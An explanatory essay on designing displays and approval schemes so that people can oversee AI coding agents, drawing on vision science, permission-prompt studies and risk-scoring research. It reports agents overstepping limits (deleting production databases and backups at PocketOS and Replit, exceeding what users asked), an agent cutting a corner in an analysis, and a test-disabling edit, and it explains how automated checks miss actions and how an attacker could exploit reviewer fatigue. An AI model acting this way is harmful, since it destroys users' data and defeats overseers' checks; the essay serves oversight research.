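# Saliency-Guided Foveation for Human Oversight of AI Agents, and the Blind Spots It Creates

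## What the design is and how human sight limits a reviewer

Saliency-guided foveation is a proposed way to display an AI agent's work so that a person can supervise it. An agent is an AI system that carries out a task by taking actions, such as running commands or editing files. Agents can produce more actions and text than their supervisors can read, so the display would show the riskiest parts in full and with emphasis, and reduce everything else. The idea comes from the eye, which sees sharply only at the fovea, the small central part of the retina. *Foveation* means showing chosen parts of a display in full detail and the rest in less. *Saliency* is how strongly something attracts the eye, and a saliency model is a program that predicts which parts of an image people will look at.

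On April 24, 2026, the coding agent Cursor, running Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6, deleted the production database of PocketOS, a startup that makes software for car rental businesses. The agent had misinterpreted a routine task, according to OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026). Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'* reports that the deletion took a single call to the company's cloud provider and nine seconds. The call also wiped the backups, and the outage lasted 30 hours, according to Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds*. Nine months earlier, Fortune (2025) reported that a user of Replit's coding agent said it had deleted a live database with data on more than 1,200 executives during a freeze on code changes.

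Suppose a person is reviewing the log of an agent that has worked for an afternoon. The log holds 400 actions, and nearly all of them read files, edit code or run tests. Action 287 deletes a storage volume that holds production data, but it takes up one line, in the same typeface as the lines around it.

The *trajectory* is the full record of the run, made up of the agent's messages, its actions and the results it got back. The results can easily make up most of it, since running the tests once may print more text than fifty commands contain. The *reviewer* is the person who supervises the agent by reading this record. Depending on when they read it, they can approve an action, stop the agent or question what it did. If the agent has to wait for approval before action 287, the reviewer can refuse it. If the agent runs freely while the reviewer watches, the reviewer has nine seconds to stop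 a deletion like the one at PocketOS. A reviewer who reads the log the next morning can only repair the damage, from backups if there are any.

Action 287 is an *anomaly*, meaning an action the reviewer would want to stop or question if they noticed and understood it. Noticing an action is separate from understanding it, and human sight makes noticing harder than most people think.

### What a reviewer can see at once

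People see fine detail only where they point their eyes. The fovea takes up 1% or less of the retina's surface but accounts for half of the visual cortex (Vater, Wolfe and Rosenholtz, 2022, *Peripheral vision in real-world tasks*). *Seven Myths on Crowding and Peripheral Vision* (Strasburger, 2020) gives the fovea's usual width as about 5 degrees of visual angle, with a still sharper centre of about 1.4 degrees. At 60 cm from a screen, those are patches about 5 cm and 1.5 cm wide, while a monitor 53 cm wide spans about 48 degrees.

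To read anything else, the reviewer has to move their eyes. The eyes jump, then rest on a spot, and each rest is called a *fixation*. A fixation lasts 200 to 250 milliseconds, according to *Normal blindness* (Wolfe, Kosovicheva and Wolfe, 2022), so the eyes make about four a second. A reviewer who gives the 400-action log five minutes can therefore make about 1,200 fixations, or three for each action. One who watches a nine-second deletion live can make about 36.

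*Peripheral vision* covers everything outside the fovea, and its losses begin close to the point of gaze. *Crowding changes appearance systematically in peripheral, amblyopic, and developing vision* reports the smallest gap that ten adults could make out in a small figure. That gap was 2.32 minutes of arc (sixtieths of a degree) when the figure was 2.5 degrees from where they were looking, 3.68 at 5 degrees and 11.36 at 15 degrees. The whole figure was five times as wide as its gap, so it had to span about 12 minutes of arc at 2.5 degrees and 18 at 5 degrees. A lower-case letter 2.5 mm tall, seen from 60 cm, spans about 14 minutes of arc. By this rough comparison, a letter standing alone becomes unreadable somewhere between 3 and 5 cm from the point of gaze.

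Letters in a log are even harder to read in peripheral vision because of *crowding*, the failure to recognise an object because other objects are near it. *A review of interactions between peripheral and foveal vision* (Stewart, Valsecchi and Schütz, 2020) explains that the further an object is from the centre of gaze, the more space it needs around it to avoid crowding. Crowding is a separate problem from a lack of sharpness, so a better monitor will not fix it. An employer also can't use an ordinary eye test to find the reviewers who suffer least from it, because *The Bouma law accounts for crowding in 50 observers* reports a correlation of only 0.04 between sharpness at the fovea and crowding in the periphery.

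Stewart and colleagues describe peripheral vision as closer to a texture than to a blurred photograph. The viewer gets summary statistics of a region but has little access to the single elements in it. People can still use peripheral vision to grasp the gist of a scene, follow several moving objects and choose where to look next. Vater and colleagues note that something that differs strongly from its surroundings, as a red line among grey ones would, is particularly easy to detect away from the point of gaze. But a command is dangerous because of what its words mean, and a line that deletes a production volume has the same texture as a line that lists a folder. Peripheral vision therefore gives the reviewer no reason to look at action 287 unless somebody changes its appearance.

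Gaze also differs from *attention*, the selection of some things for fuller processing. People can look at something without attending to it, and they can attend to something without looking at it, which vision scientists call covert attention. Wolfe and colleagues describe a search for a letter T among Ls, with about 17 letters close enough to the point of gaze to recognise. At 20 letters a second, the rate they find plausible, a viewer gets through four or five of them in one fixation. Even at 40 to 50 a second, about the highest rate anyone proposes, the viewer gets through only 8 to 12, but still has the impression of having seen the whole patch of letters.

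Asking reviewers what they have read is not a reliable way to find out. *Eye Movements in Medical Image Perception* (Wu and Wolfe, 2019) describes an experiment in which people viewed a scene for three seconds and then clicked on the 12 places where they thought they had looked. They did no better than when they guessed where somebody else would have looked. A reviewer who says in good faith "I went through all of it" may therefore be reporting what a sensible person would have read rather than what they read themselves.

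### Three ways to miss an anomaly

Radiology has the best evidence on what happens when experts search a display for something rare and important. Harold Kundel and Calvin Nodine, who pioneered the study of radiologists' eye movements, had radiologists search chest X-rays for lung nodules and sorted the nodules they missed by what their eyes had done. Brunyé, Drew and colleagues (2019), in *A review of eye tracking for understanding and improving diagnostic interpretation*, give the rule:

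- In a **search miss**, the eyes never came to rest within 2.8 degrees of the nodule. About 30% of the misses were of this kind.
- In a **recognition miss**, the eyes did rest there, but for less than 600 milliseconds, and the radiologist did not pick the nodule out from its background. These made up about 25%.
- In a **decision miss**, the eyes stayed longer than 600 milliseconds and the radiologist still did not report a nodule. These made up the remaining 45%.

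All three have counterparts in the log. The reviewer may scroll past action 287 without looking at it. They may look at the line but mistake it for a routine housekeeping command. Much of inattentional blindness, the failure to notice something plainly visible because attention is elsewhere, seems to be of this kind. Or they may read the line and understand that it deletes a volume, but assume the volume belongs to a test environment and raise no objection.

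Emphasis on the screen mainly prevents search misses. A coloured box can draw the reviewer's eyes to action 287, and may hold them there long enough to prevent some recognition misses. It does little to prevent a decision miss, because the reviewer has already seen the line but doesn't know what the volume contains. If misses in agent logs had the same proportions as in those X-rays, a display that only guided the eyes, even perfectly, would be certain to remove only 30% of them.

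Some direct evidence supports this pessimism. *Finding lung nodules with and without comparative visual scanning* (Carmody, Nodine and Kundel, 1981) describes an earlier experiment in which radiologists viewed chest films in six separate sections. They found no more nodules than when they saw the films whole, and they raised 37% more false alarms. The researchers had expected the sections to reduce search misses by ensuring fuller coverage.

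I would not carry the 30/25/45 split over to agents, though, because it moves a lot from task to task.

Radiologists read CT scans by scrolling through a stack of images. Some, called drillers, keep their eyes on one spot and scroll fast, while scanners look widely over each image and scroll slowly. *The cognitive and perceptual processes that affect observer performance* puts search errors, in which the reader never looks at the target, at 60% for scanners and 30% for drillers. But *What do we know about volumetric medical image interpretation?* reports that search errors hardly occurred in a simulated flight through the colon. A scrolling log is more like a stack of images than a single film, so reviewers may well miss more by never looking. This is a guess, and there seems to be no published breakdown of error types for agent logs.

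The three kinds also leave out some cases. *Six ways of failing to see (and why the differences matter)* (Nartker, Firestone and colleagues, 2023) adds people who see a thing and then forget it, and people who see it but lack the confidence to report it. In the paper's experiments, people who denied noticing anything unusual could still say, better than chance, whether the unexpected object had been on the left or the right. A reviewer who has to justify every interruption has a similar motive to keep quiet about a half-seen problem. Changing the consequences of a false alarm for the reviewer might help where a brighter box probably would not.

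### From smaller video files to oversight

The technique began as a way to shrink video files. A viewer who looks at one part of a frame sees the rest with peripheral vision, so an encoder can blur the rest to save space. This requires knowing where the viewer will look. Most systems of the time measured or assumed the viewer's gaze. Dhavale and Itti (2003), in *Saliency-Based Multi-Foveated MPEG Compression*, objected that this often fails in uncontrolled settings or without the necessary equipment, and proposed predicting gaze with a saliency model instead.

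In *Automatic Foveation for Video Compression Using a Neurobiological Model of Visual Attention*, Itti (2004) used a model to pick out salient places in video from low-level visual cues, then blurred each frame more heavily the further a point lay from those places. Itti tried 63 variants on an outdoor scene, varying the number and shape of the sharp regions, the maximum blur and the way salient places competed with one another. Foveation compressed the video by a further factor of 1.1 to 8.5. Itti then compared two variants with the recorded fixations of 4 to 6 people on 50 varied clips, totalling more than 45,000 frames. The overlap between the model's sharp regions and the places where people looked was significantly greater than chance, and the foveated clips were on average about half the size of the originals.

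Predictions of where people look can be better than chance and still often be wrong. In *Visual attention guided bit allocation in video compression*, a later study with 14 viewers and 50 clips, the predictions scored 0.773, where guessing scores 0.5 and perfect prediction scores 1. Lyudvichenko, Erofeev and colleagues found in *A semiautomatic saliency model and its application to video compression* that the recorded gaze of a single viewer clearly outperformed the automatic models of the time.

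This hardly matters for video, but oversight has a deeper problem that even a perfect saliency model would not solve. An encoder keeps detail where people will look anyway, but a reviewer of an agent needs help with the places where they might not look.

A little notation makes the inversion plain. Let *r* be an action's *risk score*, a number estimating how much harm the action could do and how likely that is. Let *g* be the chance that the reviewer looks at the action without help. The encoder hands out detail according to *g*. The oversight display should hand out detail according to *r*, and should put its emphasis where

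r × (1 − g)

is largest, that is, on risky actions that the reviewer would probably pass over. Suppose that a failed test prints forty lines of red text, with *r* = 1 and *g* = 0.9, while action 287 has *r* = 50 and *g* = 0.05. The product is 0.1 for the failed test and 47.5 for the deletion. The encoder's rule would sharpen the failed test and blur the deletion. (The formula treats looking as noticing, which recognition and decision misses show to be too generous, so it understates the risk that remains once the reviewer has looked.)

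Mistakes are also more serious after the inversion. If an encoder blurs a part of the frame that the viewer happens to look at, the viewer sees the blur and knows something is wrong. But if an oversight display reduces an anomaly to a grey summary line, the reviewer looks elsewhere, as designed, and nothing on the screen reveals the error.

Radiologists already do something like this. Experts look at less of an image than novices do, and in one study that Wu and Wolfe cite, they searched on average only 26% of the lung tissue while covering 75% of the nodules. Wu and Wolfe suggest that an AI system could learn where in an image a target might be and where it could never be. Learning where harm could never be is much harder with agent trajectories, because lungs vary little from one patient to the next, while an agent can do damage through a command that no earlier trajectory contained.

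### The design, step by step

The whole design is a sequence of five steps, here with the 400-action log as the example.

1. *Score risk.* A program gives each action a risk score. Deleting a storage volume should score high and reading a file should score low.
2. *Predict gaze.* A saliency model, or recordings of real reviewers, estimates which parts of the log would attract the eye unaided. The forty red lines would, and action 287 would not.
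3. *Reduce the rest.* The display shrinks, folds or summarises the low-risk actions. Perhaps 380 of the 400 become short grey lines that the reviewer can open.
4. *Mark.* The display adds *marks*, meaning any visible emphasis such as a colour, a box or an arrow, to the risky parts, and most strongly to those that the reviewer would otherwise pass over.
5. *Test.* The operator inserts harmless fake anomalies, some of them in the reduced parts, and counts how many the reviewers notice.

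The order matters because a scoring error affects every later step. If the program mistakes action 287 for routine cleanup, the display collapses it and highlights something else. The reviewer is then worse off than with the plain log, and only the test can reveal this.

Reducing the rest makes judgment harder even when the scores are right. The radiologists whom Carmody and colleagues recorded looked back and forth between a suspected nodule and normal parts of the chest for 19% of the nodules they reported with high confidence and 83% of those they reported with low confidence. They needed the normal tissue to judge the doubtful spot, which would explain the extra false alarms when they saw the films in pieces. A reviewer deciding whether a deletion is legitimate also needs context, which may be a routine line from two hundred actions earlier that shows whether the agent created the volume.

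No one appears to have published a trial of the whole sequence on agent output, so the case for it rests on evidence about its parts. The closest proposal in AI safety writing is a forum post that recommends fast visual displays for human oversight but reports no results. The post argues that a weaker but trusted AI system could usually make decisions that take a person only minutes, which leaves humans the rare high-stakes decisions and the areas where such systems are not robust enough. Because humans read too slowly to make these decisions quickly, it argues, the display should use the visual system's ability to process many things in parallel. It suggests colouring each token (a word or piece of a word) in the model's output by the reading of a *probe*, a small classifier that checks the model's internal activity for a property such as deception. It also suggests emoji that label what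 the agent is doing, images generated from the model's internal activity, and moving swarms of particles that represent many agents at once.

What is known about human vision supports about half of this idea. A coloured token can catch the eye from across the screen, but the reviewer still has to bring the fovea to the words to read them. For the swarms and generated images, the nearest evidence again comes from radiology. In experiments that Wu and Wolfe describe, radiologists who saw a mammogram for as little as a quarter of a second could tell abnormal cases from normal ones better than chance. But they did no better than chance at pointing to the most suspicious spot, however confident they felt. A reviewer who got a similar impression from an agent's run would have a reason to open the log, but would still have to search it for action 287.

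## Deciding what to ask of a human reviewer, and how often

The operator of an agent has to decide which actions need a person's decision before a display can help. Coding agents have commonly relied on the *permission prompt*, in which the agent stops before a command that could change something, shows the command and waits for the user to allow or refuse it. An afternoon of 400 actions might produce a hundred such prompts. One of them would be for action 287, the deletion of the production volume, and the evidence suggests that most people would approve it.

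### What people catch when the agent asks about every command

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes an experiment with 1,053 paid professional testers. They did coding work with the company's agent, Claude Code, in an environment set up for the study, and answered its permission prompts. Partway through each session, a clearly dangerous command replaced the text of one prompt. Only the text changed, so approving it did no harm. Of the testers, 143 (13.6%) refused it. Auto mode, in which a language model checks proposed actions and blocks those it judges too dangerous, stopped 937 of the same commands (89%).

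The check blocked 800 commands that the testers had approved, while the testers blocked only 6 that the check let through. This means that the check and the testers both blocked 137 commands and both missed 110. Of the 116 commands that the check missed, the testers caught 6, about 5%. A company that ran the check and also asked a person about every command would have stopped 943 commands instead of 937, so having people review single commands added almost nothing to the check.

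The testers also got worse during a session, blocking about 17% of the dangerous commands early on and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the check's rate stayed flat. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* uses the term *approval fatigue* for no longer paying close attention to what one approves. But fatigue can't be the main problem, since testers missed about 83% even early in a session. By these figures, asking less often would bring a reviewer back to 17% at best, unless something else about the prompts changed too. The decline itself is also a little uncertain, because Anthropic does not report assigning session lengths at random, and people who get through 50 prompts may just click faster.

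The testers knew that someone was evaluating them, but not on what. They had no reason to act more vigilant than usual, so the experiment fairly measures how people treat prompts they think are unimportant. It can't show how vigilant an engineer is over their own production system. The testers had nothing of their own to lose, and some may have reasoned, correctly, that a command can't do much damage in an environment built for a study. An engineer whose customers depend on a database might read a deletion command more closely than the testers did, or even less closely if they had already approved many commands on that system.

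Anthropic's data from real work point the same way but are weaker evidence. Anthropic had a model grade the harm in sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. Of the flagged sessions run with manual approval, 6.3% contained harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for and that was at least as serious as deleting rows from a production database. In auto mode, 2.4% did. But users choose their own mode, and these are shares of flagged sessions, so part of the gap may come from who uses which mode and for what.

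### Why people miss what rarely comes

People searching for something are more likely to miss it when it rarely appears. Psychologists call this the *low-prevalence effect*, where prevalence is the share of cases that contain a target. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* describes the experiment that started this line of research, in which misses rose from 7% to 30% when targets went from 50% of trials to 1%. Experience gives little protection. According to *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*, miss rates run as high as 30% among radiologists and 95% among baggage screeners. One anomaly in 400 actions is a prevalence of 0.25%, which is below the 1% in the experiment.

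The usual explanation comes from signal detection theory, which splits performance into two quantities. *Sensitivity*, written d′, is how well a person can tell targets from everything else. The *criterion*, written c, is how much evidence they demand before they call something a target. With Φ for the cumulative normal distribution,

miss rate = Φ(c − d′/2) and false-alarm rate = Φ(−c − d′/2).

A reviewer with d′ = 2.5 and a neutral criterion of 0 misses 11% of the anomalies and objects to 11% of the harmless actions. If the criterion rises to 0.75, the same reviewer misses 31% and objects to only 2%. They can still tell dangerous commands from safe ones just as well, but they need more convincing before they object. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026), a meta-analysis of 62 comparisons from 29 publications, says earlier work consistently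 found that rarity mainly shifts the criterion and leaves sensitivity unchanged. A course on what dangerous commands look like would therefore target sensitivity, when the problem is the criterion.

Feedback seems to matter as well. Caruso and colleagues cite a road-hazard experiment in which the effect appeared only when people learned after each trial whether they had been right. They also cite work on spotting abnormal blood cells that found the same in novices and experts. Reviewers get something close to that feedback all day, because they approve commands and nothing breaks.

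Mind wandering, a newer explanation, better fits the decline over a session. In *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) had 60 people search for a T among Ls over 1,420 trials, with a T present in either 10% or 50% of them. After a quarter of the trials, the program asked whether they had been thinking about the search or about something else. People missed more targets when their minds had wandered, and in most of the analyses, mind wandering accounted for most of the low-prevalence effect. Participants received no feedback, and the criterion seems to move least without it, so both explanations may be right, each in its own setting. A high criterion could explain why Anthropic's testers missed so much from the start, and mind wandering could explain why they then got worse. This is a guess, because neither study used permission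 prompts.

People do much better under easier conditions. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 people without software backgrounds supervised an assistant through a scripted day of 18 actions, such as answering email and booking travel, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for. The 34 people who approved every action one by one blocked 59.6% of this overreach, more than four times the rate of Anthropic's testers, and still let 94.1% of the necessary actions through. Yan's prompts described consequences in plain words, overreach made up 39% of the actions instead of one prompt in a session, and the whole study took about 11 minutes. We can't tell from this comparison which of these differences mattered. The two studies also measured different things, since overreach is partly a matter of taste. Some of what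 Yan counted as missed overreach is hardly a failure of oversight, such as when 30 of the 34 let the assistant call the airport to confirm a flight.

### Commands, plans and boundaries

Claude Code's users approve 97% of permission prompts, according to Anthropic's August figures. That rate alone doesn't show that users are careless, because if 97 commands in 100 are harmless, a perfect reviewer would approve 97. But when Claude presents a plan for approval before starting work, users reject it 39% of the time. The same people who approve nearly every command will apparently push back when they have something larger and more readable to judge.

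I would read the 39% with some care, though.

 A user may reject a plan simply because they prefer another approach, so the figure is not a detection rate.

Reviewers often cannot judge a single command even when they read it. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyses 290 reports of agents damaging files and finds that user review contributed to 105. In 31 reports, the prompt did not tell users what they needed to know. For example, `python3 setup.py` looks routine, but approving it lets the agent run whatever code the script contains. In 80 reports, the user had switched on automatic approval for everything, often to escape hundreds of prompts per session.

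An operator who asks for approval too often may end up with no reviewer, because many users switch the prompts off. Anthropic found that 62% of Claude Code users had at some point bypassed permissions or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, and that a quarter of interactive sessions started with the checks bypassed. The share of sessions in which users approve everything automatically also grows with experience, from about 20% for new users, according to The Decoder, to over 40% by the 750th session, according to Resilient Cyber's *the human in the loop illusion*.

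*From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) points out that a person who approves a high-level plan cannot catch a low-level error in a command's arguments. In *The Oversight Fallacy*, Passi and Singh (2026) describe a case from a biology lab in which an agent had to compare how fast fruit flies moved with a light on and off, by averaging each fly's speed and then averaging across the flies. The agent instead used one fly to represent the group. That fly happened to be typical, so the result fell within tolerance, and only checking the intermediate steps revealed the shortcut. A plan reviewer would also have missed the PocketOS deletion if the plan described the routine task the agent had set out to do.

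People can say where the agent's permission ends, which an automated check often can't work out. *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested the automated checks of Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex and Alibaba's Qwen Code on loosely worded requests, such as one to delete old experiment files. The checks approved 54%, 93% and 80% of the actions that exceeded the permitted scope. These results seriously qualify Anthropic's 89%. A check can recognise a plainly dangerous command from its text, but a command that deletes a colleague's files looks the same as one that deletes the user's own.

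Of the 143 out-of-scope actions, 132 broke a rule that appeared neither in the request nor in anything the agent had read. Yang and colleagues then added a statement of which environment, owner and component the agent could touch. Miss rates fell from 67–92% to 8–26%, and the checks wrongly blocked fewer permitted actions. When the agents reran the 128 operations tasks with these statements, they proposed no out-of-scope actions in 384 runs. Stronger models did not reliably help. The statements came from the benchmark's answer key, whereas a real user has to think of each rule before the agent breaks it, so the results show what a perfectly informed user could achieve.

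Other tests find the same weakness. In Anthropic's earlier post, auto mode missed 17% of 52 real actions in which Claude had gone further than its user wanted. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the check identified the danger but wrongly inferred that the user had consented. *Task-Conditioned Least-Privilege Learning for Executable Terminal and MCP Agents* (2026) cites outside testing in which the miss rate was as high as 81% and 36.8% of actions fell outside what the check covers.

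Yan's experiment suggests that people have trouble setting such boundaries once and for all. One group wrote standing rules for four kinds of action: spending money, sending or publishing, deleting, and reading private information. They could choose "allow", "ask" or "never" for each, and chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules. Most decisions therefore came back to them one at a time, and they approved 133 of the 199 overreaching actions they saw. This group blocked about 20 percentage points less overreach than people who reviewed every action individually, though Yan recruited some of the group later, without random assignment. A general rule about deletion is hard to commit to because some deletions are fine. A narrower rule, such as "Only files in the test environment that belong to me", is easier, and an operator can ask for it at the start of each task.

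### How many prompts a reviewer can take

Suppose the automated check handles most commands and sends only the doubtful ones to a person. Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, simulates how many it should send. Each action gets a risk score from 0 to 100. Below a threshold the action runs, and above it the system *escalates* the action, meaning it asks the reviewer. The reviewer tires with the number of escalations, ℓ, and their reliability R, the chance that they stop a dangerous action, is

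R(ℓ) = max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 × max(0, ℓ − C)).

C is the reviewer's capacity. With C = 25, the reviewer catches everything up to the 25th prompt, and then the catch rate falls by two percentage points with each further prompt. It is 60% at the 45th prompt and stays at 20% from the 65th on.

Turan applied this to 125 agent actions, 83 of them dangerous enough to need approval or blocking. When the system escalated every action, 57% of the dangerous ones got through, because nearly half of the prompts reached the reviewer when they were catching only one in five dangerous actions. Escalating 64% of the actions worked best, letting 42% of the dangerous ones through. Below that rate, the system itself let too many through without review. For a reviewer with a capacity of 50, the best rate was 72%, which let 22% of the dangerous actions through, compared with 39% at full escalation.

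A short calculation shows where the turning point comes from. Add one prompt near the start of a session that is long enough to exhaust the reviewer. Every later prompt moves back one place, and together the later prompts lose the difference between fresh and tired reliability. Let *p* be the chance that the added action is dangerous and *d* the average chance for the later ones. If all dangerous actions are equally harmful, asking pays only when

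p > d × (1 − R_tired / R_fresh).

With Turan's numbers, the threshold is 1 − 0.2/1, or 0.8. An extra prompt is worth it only if the action is at least 80% as likely to be dangerous as the average action the reviewer will see later. Otherwise the prompt uses up attention that would do more good on later actions.

Turan assumed the fatigue curve rather than fitting it to real reviewers, and says the advantage of partial escalation follows directly from it. The curve also starts at perfect reliability, whereas Anthropic's testers started at 17%. But the threshold depends only on the ratio of tired to fresh reliability, and a fall from 17% to 5% gives a factor of 0.71, close to Turan's 0.8. If the decline in Anthropic's data is real, the advice to leave out low-risk prompts still holds, but a reviewer would stop far fewer dangerous actions than Turan's curve implies.

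An attacker could exploit the same fatigue by burying one malicious action among harmless ones. In Turan's simulation, a system that escalated 88% of routine actions let the attack succeed 40% of the time after 50 harmless actions. A system that escalated 26% resisted the attack until there were about 100 harmless actions. These results also depend on the assumed curve.

Turan also asked whether reviewers would agree on what is risky. Three personas of a language model, one cautious, one pragmatic and one strict about compliance, labelled the 125 actions. They reached a Fleiss' kappa of 0.52, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The pragmatic persona called 87 actions safe and the cautious one 45. This shows that labels depend heavily on how much risk a rater is told to tolerate, but it doesn't measure how much human reviewers would disagree. The simulation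 uses Turan's own labels to define "dangerous".

*When Should Users Check?* (Zhou, Roy and colleagues, 2026) presents a model that places checkpoints where the expected total time is shortest. Each check takes the user a little time, but an error found late forces the agent to redo everything after it. In a trial with 48 people, tasks took 13.54% less time than when users checked only at the end, and 81% preferred the intermediate checkpoints. This approach works when the agent can fix a mistake by redoing the work. An irreversible action, such as deleting a volume that has no backup, needs its own prompt before it runs.

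### Whether human review is worth having

Some researchers think better timing will not be enough, because working with agents wears down the abilities that oversight needs. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) describe this in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* as "oversight degrades the overseer". They build on what Lisanne Bainbridge called the irony of automation in 1983. She argued that the more a system does by itself, the less practice its operator gets, and the less prepared the operator is for the unusual case when they have to step in. They also point to *automation bias*, the tendency to follow a machine's suggestion when one's own judgment or the evidence should overrule it.

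They also describe a possible feedback loop. If developers train on approval as a sign of success, tired reviewers will reward confident summaries and easily skimmed plans. The next agent then produces more of both, and its reviewers scrutinise even less.

Passi and Singh put more of the blame on the limited information and control that reviewers are given. They say a person can intervene in time only if they know what the system can do, can see what it is doing and have real control over it, but builders tend to supply a pause button and neglect the rest. In one example, five cooperating agents exchanged 90 messages, totaling 7,230 words, to answer one question about the birthplaces of US presidents. Passi and Singh warn that a reviewer without adequate information and control becomes a "moral crumple zone", someone who absorbs the blame for a failure they had no means to prevent. They also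 argue that reliable agents can be harder to oversee than unreliable ones because people grow complacent.

The evidence for this case is uneven. Anthropic's experiment and the work on rare targets support the claim that attention fails within a session. The claim that reviewers lose their skills over months is based on studies of other tasks, such as essay writing, and on developers' accounts of their own experience. The training loop is plausible, but Mitchell and colleagues describe it only as a possibility.

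It seems right to leave approval of routine commands to machines, but neither group of critics wants to remove people altogether. Mitchell and colleagues would treat expert attention as scarce and reserve it for decisions that need human judgment. Even Anthropic, which has a product to sell, tells users to review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves. An automated check that misses 11% of plainly dangerous commands is much better than no check, but 11% is a lot when one miss can destroy a company's data. The engineer may also know something that isn't in the agent's record, such as that the "old" volume holds last year's invoices.

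People are bad at detecting anomalies that are rare among the actions they see, so reserving them for a few decisions can help if the filter selects the anomalies. If a filter picks ten of the 400 actions and action 287 is one of them, prevalence rises from 0.25% to 10%. A reviewer with five minutes can then spend 30 seconds, or about 120 fixations, on each action, instead of about three fixations. That should help a great deal, but untrained searchers in the laboratory can miss 40% of targets even at 10% prevalence. The other 390 actions run without anyone's approval, so the arrangement fails if the filter leaves action 287 among them.

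## Scoring the agent's actions for risk

An operator who wants reviewers to read ten actions out of 400 needs risk scores to choose the ten. To calculate a score, the operator has to estimate how likely an action is to be an anomaly and how much harm it would do, and both estimates can be wrong.

### What a look is worth

Reviewers have little time, so an action that takes a minute to understand may crowd out three that take 20 seconds each. A simple measure of what a reviewer gains per second of reading is

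value of a look = p × h × Δ / t.

Here *p* is the chance that the action is an anomaly, *h* is the harm it would do and *t* is the reading time in seconds. The risk score *r* is *p* × *h*. Δ, the gain in detection, is the chance that the reviewer catches the anomaly if the display shows it in full, minus the chance otherwise. It replaces the earlier factor (1 − *g*), under which any anomaly the reviewer looked at counted as caught.

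Suppose a reviewer has 60 seconds to check five actions, and Δ is 0.5 for each. The units of harm are arbitrary because only comparisons matter.

| Action | Chance of anomaly | Harm | Seconds | Value per second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Push to a public repository | 0.05 | 300 | 20 | 0.375 |
| Delete production rows | 0.02 | 1000 | 30 | 0.333 |
| Install a package | 0.01 | 200 | 20 | 0.050 |
| Edit a test file | 0.10 | 10 | 15 | 0.033 |
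| Read a configuration file | 0.005 | 50 | 5 | 0.025 |

The push and the deletion are selected first and take up 50 seconds. Only the configuration file fits into the remaining ten. The test edit appears as a grey line because its estimated harm is so small, even though it is the most likely of the five to be an anomaly.

Now suppose that the test kept the company from releasing code that exposes customer data, and that the edit disables the test. The edit's harm is really 500, which makes a look at it worth 1.667 per second, more than four times as much as a look at the push. But the program still scores the harm as 10, so the display folds the edit into a grey line, creating a blind spot before any human has looked at anything. The edit's expected harm is 0.10 × 500 = 50, more than that of the push and the deletion together (35).

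An error smaller than a factor of 50 can also leave the most important action low in the ranking. The test edit should rank first whenever its harm is above 112.5, so an estimate a little over eleven times too low is enough.

Correcting the harm values creates a smaller problem. The edit, the push and the deletion together take 65 seconds to read, five more than the reviewer has. A reviewer who works down the ranking reads the edit and the push, then has too little time for the deletion. Reading the edit and the deletion instead would catch 35 units of expected harm rather than 32.5. When there are only a few large items, the operator should therefore compare whole sets of actions or give the reviewer the extra five seconds.

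A gain of 0.5 is also probably too high. Anthropic's testers were shown the dangerous command and refused it 13.6% of the time, so the gain from showing it was at most 0.136. Using the same lower gain for every action wouldn't change the ranking, but the gain probably varies between actions. The line that installs a package looks the same whether or not the package is malicious, so showing it may gain almost nothing. The harm should also count only what the reviewer can still prevent. Someone reading the log the next morning can't stop the deletion, but may be able to restore the test before the next release.

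### Rules about what an action can do

The simplest way to estimate harm is to use a list of dangerous actions. *ReplayRCA* (Canale and Soulis, 2026) does this in a simulated back office of an online retailer. An AI supervisor checks the agent only before it issues a refund, cancels an order, sends an email, adjusts the stock or declares the task complete. A run has 17 of these checks on average, while failed runs average 66 steps, so the supervisor skips roughly three quarters of the steps. This works because the shop has fewer than twenty tools and its designers know which actions are irreversible. A coding agent that can run any script has no fixed set of actions to list.

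*OpenClawBench* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) uses a finer rule to score its collection of 31,264 tool-use runs of the agent framework OpenClaw, driven by six different models. The rule adds 2.2 points for each step that writes to an outside file or service, 2.8 for each change to stored state, 1.6 for each sign of an error and 3.0 for each write that coincides with uncertainty. It then sorts the runs into low, medium and high risk by their total points.

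The exact weights make little difference. An anomalous run outscored a normal one 75.6% of the time with the original weights and 71.9% of the time with every weight set to 1. An operator can therefore start with a plain count of writes, errors and doubts.

But rules of this kind miss a lot. A language model labelled the runs for five kinds of bad process:

- pressing on despite signs that the agent can't do the task
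- writing before resolving an ambiguity
- committing to something on weak evidence
- changing something outside too early
- ignoring an error and going on to riskier actions

Among the runs that completed their task, the model labelled 2,904 as anomalous. Only 1,765 of these were in the high-risk group, and the other 39% had low or medium scores. Even this result overstates how well the rule works, because the labelling model could see each run's risk group. For the same reason, the finding that 93% of high-risk runs were anomalous is partly circular. An action based on weak evidence can look ordinary, and no list of dangerous commands would include it.

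### Finding the bad run and finding the bad step

Trained detectors learn from examples to recognize runs that go wrong. The display has to mark single lines, so it also needs the location of the error.

In *TrajAD*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) took correct runs, corrupted one step in each and had a language model continue from there, so they knew where each error was. Some of the corrupted steps were mistakes in reasoning or tool use, some were useless loops and detours, and in others the agent carried on with a task that was already finished or impossible. The resulting dataset has 31,742 anomalous runs, each paired with its correct original. People who checked a sample of 500 agreed with the labelled step 94.5% of the time.

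The researchers then trained a small 4-billion-parameter model on these pairs. It caught 82% of the anomalous runs, but only 54% of the time did it both name the exact step and give a roughly matching description of the error. Similar models without the training did both 3% to 9% of the time. The test requires a description because models had scored about 71.5% on location alone, often by guessing the right step number without identifying the error.

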